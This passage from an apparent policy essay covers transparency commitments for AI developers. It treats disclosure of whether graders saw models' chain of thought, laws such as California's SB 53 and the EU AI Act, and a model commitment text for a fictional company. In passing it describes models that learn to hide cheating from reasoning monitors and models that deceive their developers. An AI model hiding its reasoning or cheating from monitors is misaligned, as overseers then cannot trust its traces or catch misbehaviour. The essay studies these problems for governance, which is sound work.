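| 7 | The full argument about risk, with staff disagreements | A fair amount: where the reasoning is weak | Moderate: staff time and legal exposure | The logic well, the facts only partly |
| 8 | The exact size of the training run | Some: turns percentages into amounts | High: reveals the company's strategy | Well, from company records |
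| 9 | Large numbers of raw reasoning traces | A lot: how the model reasons in practice | High: copying, and pressure to make traces look good | Well, by running the model |
| 10 | Training code and reward formulas | A lot, to experts | Very high: gives away the methods | Well, by inspecting and rerunning the code |
| 11 | Model weights | Some: allows independent tests | Extreme: nobody can take them back | Well |

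Companies should publish the first seven items, with redactions where necessary. The next three are suited to confidential review. Even the total transparency proposal would keep the weights secret.

The order depends partly on what a reader fears most. In 2025 Kokotajlo worried most that a company might build extremely capable AI in secret, and someone who shares that concern could reasonably rank disclosures about internal models first. Someone more worried about foreign competition might rank them below the written argument about risk. But both should want the first three disclosures, which reveal almost nothing about how to build a better model.

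### Why a yes-or-no answer on graded traces costs little

The top-ranked disclosure can begin with a yes or no for each grader, stating whether it received the model's reasoning. Suppose Larkfield used ten graders and says that only the safety grader did. A competitor would learn only that Larkfield used a method DeepSeek had already published for R1. To copy what Larkfield did, the competitor would still need the grader's instructions, the training tasks and the weight of the safety score. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published more detail than that about their accidents.

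The same "yes" can change how a reader interprets other results. Suppose Larkfield reports that its monitor found cheating in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. Ignoring false alarms, the true rate is about 1.25 per 1,000 if the monitor catches 80% of cheating. It is about 71 per 1,000 if training has taught the model to hide its cheating as well as the worst model in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, where the monitor caught only 1.4%. After a "yes", readers need evidence about the monitor before they can rely on the lower figure. The higher figure may still be wrong, because the grader may have had no effect on the traces.

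A company that says it trained on chain of thought may look worse than a competitor that says nothing, and a company that says it didn't may later discover that it was wrong, as Anthropic did. Beyond these risks, disclosure mostly requires checking whether such training happened, which a company should do anyway if it uses the chain of thought to decide whether its model is safe.

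## Making a transparency commitment hold

Larkfield has disclosed a lot about Corvid-2, but it hasn't promised to do the same for Corvid-3. If Corvid-3's traces are much less informative, Larkfield could leave the monitorability results out of the next card without breaking a promise. Companies can drop a disclosure even without a motive, as Anthropic may have done when it didn't mention training on reasoning in its original card for Opus 4.5.

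A habit becomes a commitment when outsiders can tell whether the company has broken it. For this, the commitment needs six parts:

| Part | Wording that outsiders can't check | Wording that they can |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "We will be open about training." | State for each grader whether it received the reasoning. |
| Trigger | "For major models" | For any model that somebody outside the company can use, including a preview |
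| Date | "In due course" | On the first day of outside access |
| Public record | None | A page with the due date and publication date for each model |
| Rule for changes | "We may update this policy." | 60 days' notice, with reasons, and no effect on models already in training |
| Consequence | None | No new customers for the model until Larkfield publishes |

### The White House pledges of 2023

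In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary pledges from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The pledges included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and publicly reporting what models can and can't do. The version seven companies signed in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company slightly behind the leader could release a model without having to meet the pledges. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version included compliance monitoring or penalties.

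In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the 16 companies' pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

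A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or kept it without publishing any evidence. Suppose one company keeps 24 of the 30 promises but documents only 15, while another keeps 16 and documents them all. The first scores 50% and the second 53%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, since only one of the eight pledges was about public reporting. They defend their rule by arguing that the companies made the pledges publicly and control what they publish. Even for the security of model weights, where secrecy is most justified, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator.

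This seems a fair way to measure accountability, but 53% is not the share of promises that companies kept. That distinction mostly disappears for a promise to publish something, because a disclosure that a careful search can't find is of little use. Even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that make neither got full marks. The study gives the lowest average, for the security of model weights, as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its company scores fit only 17%.

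The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the pledges were vague. For example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking that promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance and apply only to companies for which they make sense. They also suggest that each company report on its progress, for example after six months. Such a report could help show whether the pledges changed anything, which the scores alone cannot establish. The first companies to sign scored highest, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the pledges better fitted what those companies were already doing.

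### The Seoul exception for commercial secrets

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other safety commitments. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Outsiders could check the second promise easily because it named a document and a date.

The general promise of transparency has a large exception. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the AGORA archive of AI policy, lets a company withhold information if publishing it would make harm more likely or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

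Some exception is necessary, and weighing the commercial harm against the public benefit is a reasonable principle. But the company makes that judgment itself, and nobody reviews it. Larkfield could claim that knowing which graders received Corvid-2's reasoning would help its competitors, even if it would tell them almost nothing useful. The commitments also ask companies to give trusted parties, such as their home governments, the details they can't publish. A tighter exception would list in advance what a company may withhold, and require it to mark each omission and show the missing text to a reviewer.

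### What the laws require

California has passed three relevant laws. SB 53 is in force and covers developers, while SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, mainly concern their auditors. The table also includes the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | What it requires on evaluations | How it could reach training on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, by the day of release. | A company has to follow its own published safety framework, which could include a rule on reasoning. |
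| SB 813 | The state will designate expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. | It has no rule on reasoning. |
| AB 1405 | Auditors have to register, meet rules on independence and report their results and limitations. | An audit report has to describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks have to evaluate them. | Developers have to document their training methods and show regulators the documents on request. |

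None of these laws directly requires a developer to tell the public whether it trained a model on the model's chain of thought. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

#### SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It has most of the six parts of a commitment, including a trigger, a date and a penalty. But its duty to report on evaluations is weak because it doesn't define how much detail a summary needs. Larkfield's original disclosure, with one score, one threshold and an unnamed outside evaluator, might come close to satisfying that duty.

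The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it is stricter than the Seoul exception. The company has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 can also turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Suppose Larkfield promises in its safety framework that no grader will receive a model's reasoning if the company uses that reasoning as evidence of safety. If it breaks this promise, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to this penalty, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. However, specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer might advise Larkfield to leave this one out.

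The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This could apply if a developer falsely denies training on its model's reasoning but relies on that reasoning to detect dangerous behaviour. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had never checked whether its graders received the reasoning might have trouble arguing that a flat denial was reasonable, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

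Accidental training on reasoning probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident, which companies have to report to the state within 15 days. The definition covers certain events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. So this rule probably wouldn't have required Anthropic and OpenAI to report that graders had received their models' reasoning.

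Two other limits affect what outsiders can learn. Companies send summaries of the risks from internal models to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public would still depend on a company's own reports to hear about a model like Anthropic's Model 2. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not extend that protection to reports made to outside evaluators.

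#### SB 813 and AB 1405

SB 813 gives companies a reason to hire an auditor but doesn't require it. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that a company had an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated auditor may accept payment from the company at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. This is more permissive than METR's policy of taking no payment for risk assessments.

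Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from January 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered auditors from doing audits needed to comply with state law. An auditor can't review its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. These rules should make an audit more credible, but they don't help if a company never commissions one.

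#### Changes since October

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to introduce both laws faster and asked for recommendations on stronger ones. The results appeared on 18 November and, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), include minimum state standards, broader incident reporting, and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment.

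Minimum standards would reduce the incentive to write vague frameworks, because a company couldn't avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework. The legislature could also write the law so that independent testing during training covers what graders receive. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that in early December, Newsom was planning another order to let agencies start preparing for new AI rules before those rules pass. Developers don't yet have to follow any of these recommendations.

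### How little a disclosure can contain

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses five published summaries. Four passed, including one from Hugging Face, and the summary for the Swiss model Apertus got top marks. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

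As of March 2026, they had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. In such a paragraph, a developer might say that it used public web pages, licensed data and synthetic data. Even if this were accurate, a newspaper could not tell from it whether the developer had used its articles.

The template makes this easier to criticise, because outsiders can list the fields a company left blank. SB 53 has no template for its summaries of risk assessments, so a company can more easily claim that two paragraphs are enough. A transparency commitment should therefore list the required fields or refer to a published standard such as STREAM.

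Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of a gap in enforcement. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until later in 2026. They also argue that large companies should be able to manage what small research teams have done. This is convincing when it comes to the work of writing a summary, but a closed developer may also worry about copyright lawsuits and competitors, which are smaller concerns for a team that publishes its data anyway. The March findings cover a period when companies faced no penalty, and their behavior may have changed since.

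The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further on evaluations. Signatories with the highest-risk models send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a safety report for each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so regulators may learn a lot that the public doesn't.

### The White House accord of 2026

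On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the process.

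These duties are more specific than most of the 2023 pledges, since a company either has such a committee or doesn't. But the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditors and evaluators report to the board committee and don't have to publish their findings. A company could comply with all four layers without the public learning anything about its models.

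A new promise can also replace a stronger one, as when OpenAI tied its embedded evaluators to the accord rather than to Sam Altman's earlier pledge. A company that makes overlapping promises should state which one it is fulfilling and whether the others still apply.

### Changing a promise

The usual argument for fixed promises is that a company most needs to be bound when keeping its word becomes inconvenient. If Larkfield can drop its monitorability tests as soon as the results look bad, its promise to publish the results is worth little. But nobody knows which tests will still be informative in two years, and a company that can't revise its policy might have to keep publishing results that no longer mean anything.

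When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it weakened one commitment and added another. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced regular risk reports, through which the public later learned about Model 2.

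The new policy makes Anthropic's risks easier to see but puts weaker limits on what the company may do about them. One can defend the change by arguing that a pause by one careful company might only let less careful ones move ahead, and that revising a promise openly is better than quietly breaking it. But people who had trusted Anthropic because of the earlier pledge had no way to hold the company to it, and such a pledge was meant to withstand competition.

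Competition gives developers much less excuse for weakening most transparency commitments than for weakening a promise to pause. A company may lose its lead if it pauses for six months, but it loses very little by publishing a list of its tests.

It also matters when a company has to disclose a change. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its safety framework, along with a justification. Suppose Larkfield's framework includes a promise to publish monitorability results. On 20 May it gets a bad result for Corvid-3, on 1 June it removes the promise, and on 10 June it releases the model. Under this rule alone, it could wait until 1 July to announce the change, three weeks after the release.

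Larkfield could prevent this by applying weaker terms only to models whose training begins after the announcement, so the old promise would still cover Corvid-3. Stronger terms can take effect immediately, because nobody who relied on the old ones loses anything. If publishing a result turned out to be dangerous, Larkfield could use its exception for hazardous details instead of rewriting the commitment.

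### Commitment text for reasoning traces and evaluations

A developer could adapt the text below, which the fictional company Larkfield publishes for all its future models. The text requires the company to disclose training on reasoning but doesn't ban it.

> For every new model, we will publish a statement on whether and how we trained it on its reasoning, covering all training after pretraining. The statement will list every grader and group of human raters that received the reasoning, the share of reinforcement learning episodes this affected, and every reward or penalty for the reasoning's content, style, language or length. It will describe any reasoning traces we used for fine-tuning, who or what wrote them, how we filtered them, and any changes we made to the training because of something we read in the traces. It will also explain how we searched for accidental exposure, how many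 grader inputs we checked and what we found. Finally, it will report how well a monitor that we did not use in training detects misbehaviour, with separate results for each test and the same settings as for our previous model. If we later discover that a statement was wrong, we will publish a correction within 15 days. Before we test a model for severe risks, we will give the Tern Institute a dated list of the tests, with the risk each covers, the version of the model and the score that would raise an alert. We will publish the whole list with the results, and explain why we dropped any test and whether we had already seen its score. With each result we will report the number of tasks and attempts, the tools and safeguards, the uncertainty, the scoring rule and any human baseline. We will also name the serious risks that we considered but did not test for. We will publish all these documents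 on the day anyone outside the company, other than a tester, gets access to the model, including to a preview. If more than 50 employees use an unreleased model, we will include the same information in our next three-monthly report. We may withhold exact reward formulas, prompts and filter instructions, the size of the training run, and details that would help an attacker, but we will mark each omission, give our reason and show Tern the full text. We will list the due date and publication date of every document on a public page, which Tern will check, and Tern may announce that we have missed a date without asking us first. We may strengthen these terms at any time. We will announce any weaker terms, with our reasons, at least 60 days before they take effect, and they will not apply to models whose training has already begun. If a document is late, we will not give the model to any new customers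 or additional employees until we publish it. These commitments are part of our safety framework under SB 53, so California's attorney general can seek a penalty if we break them.
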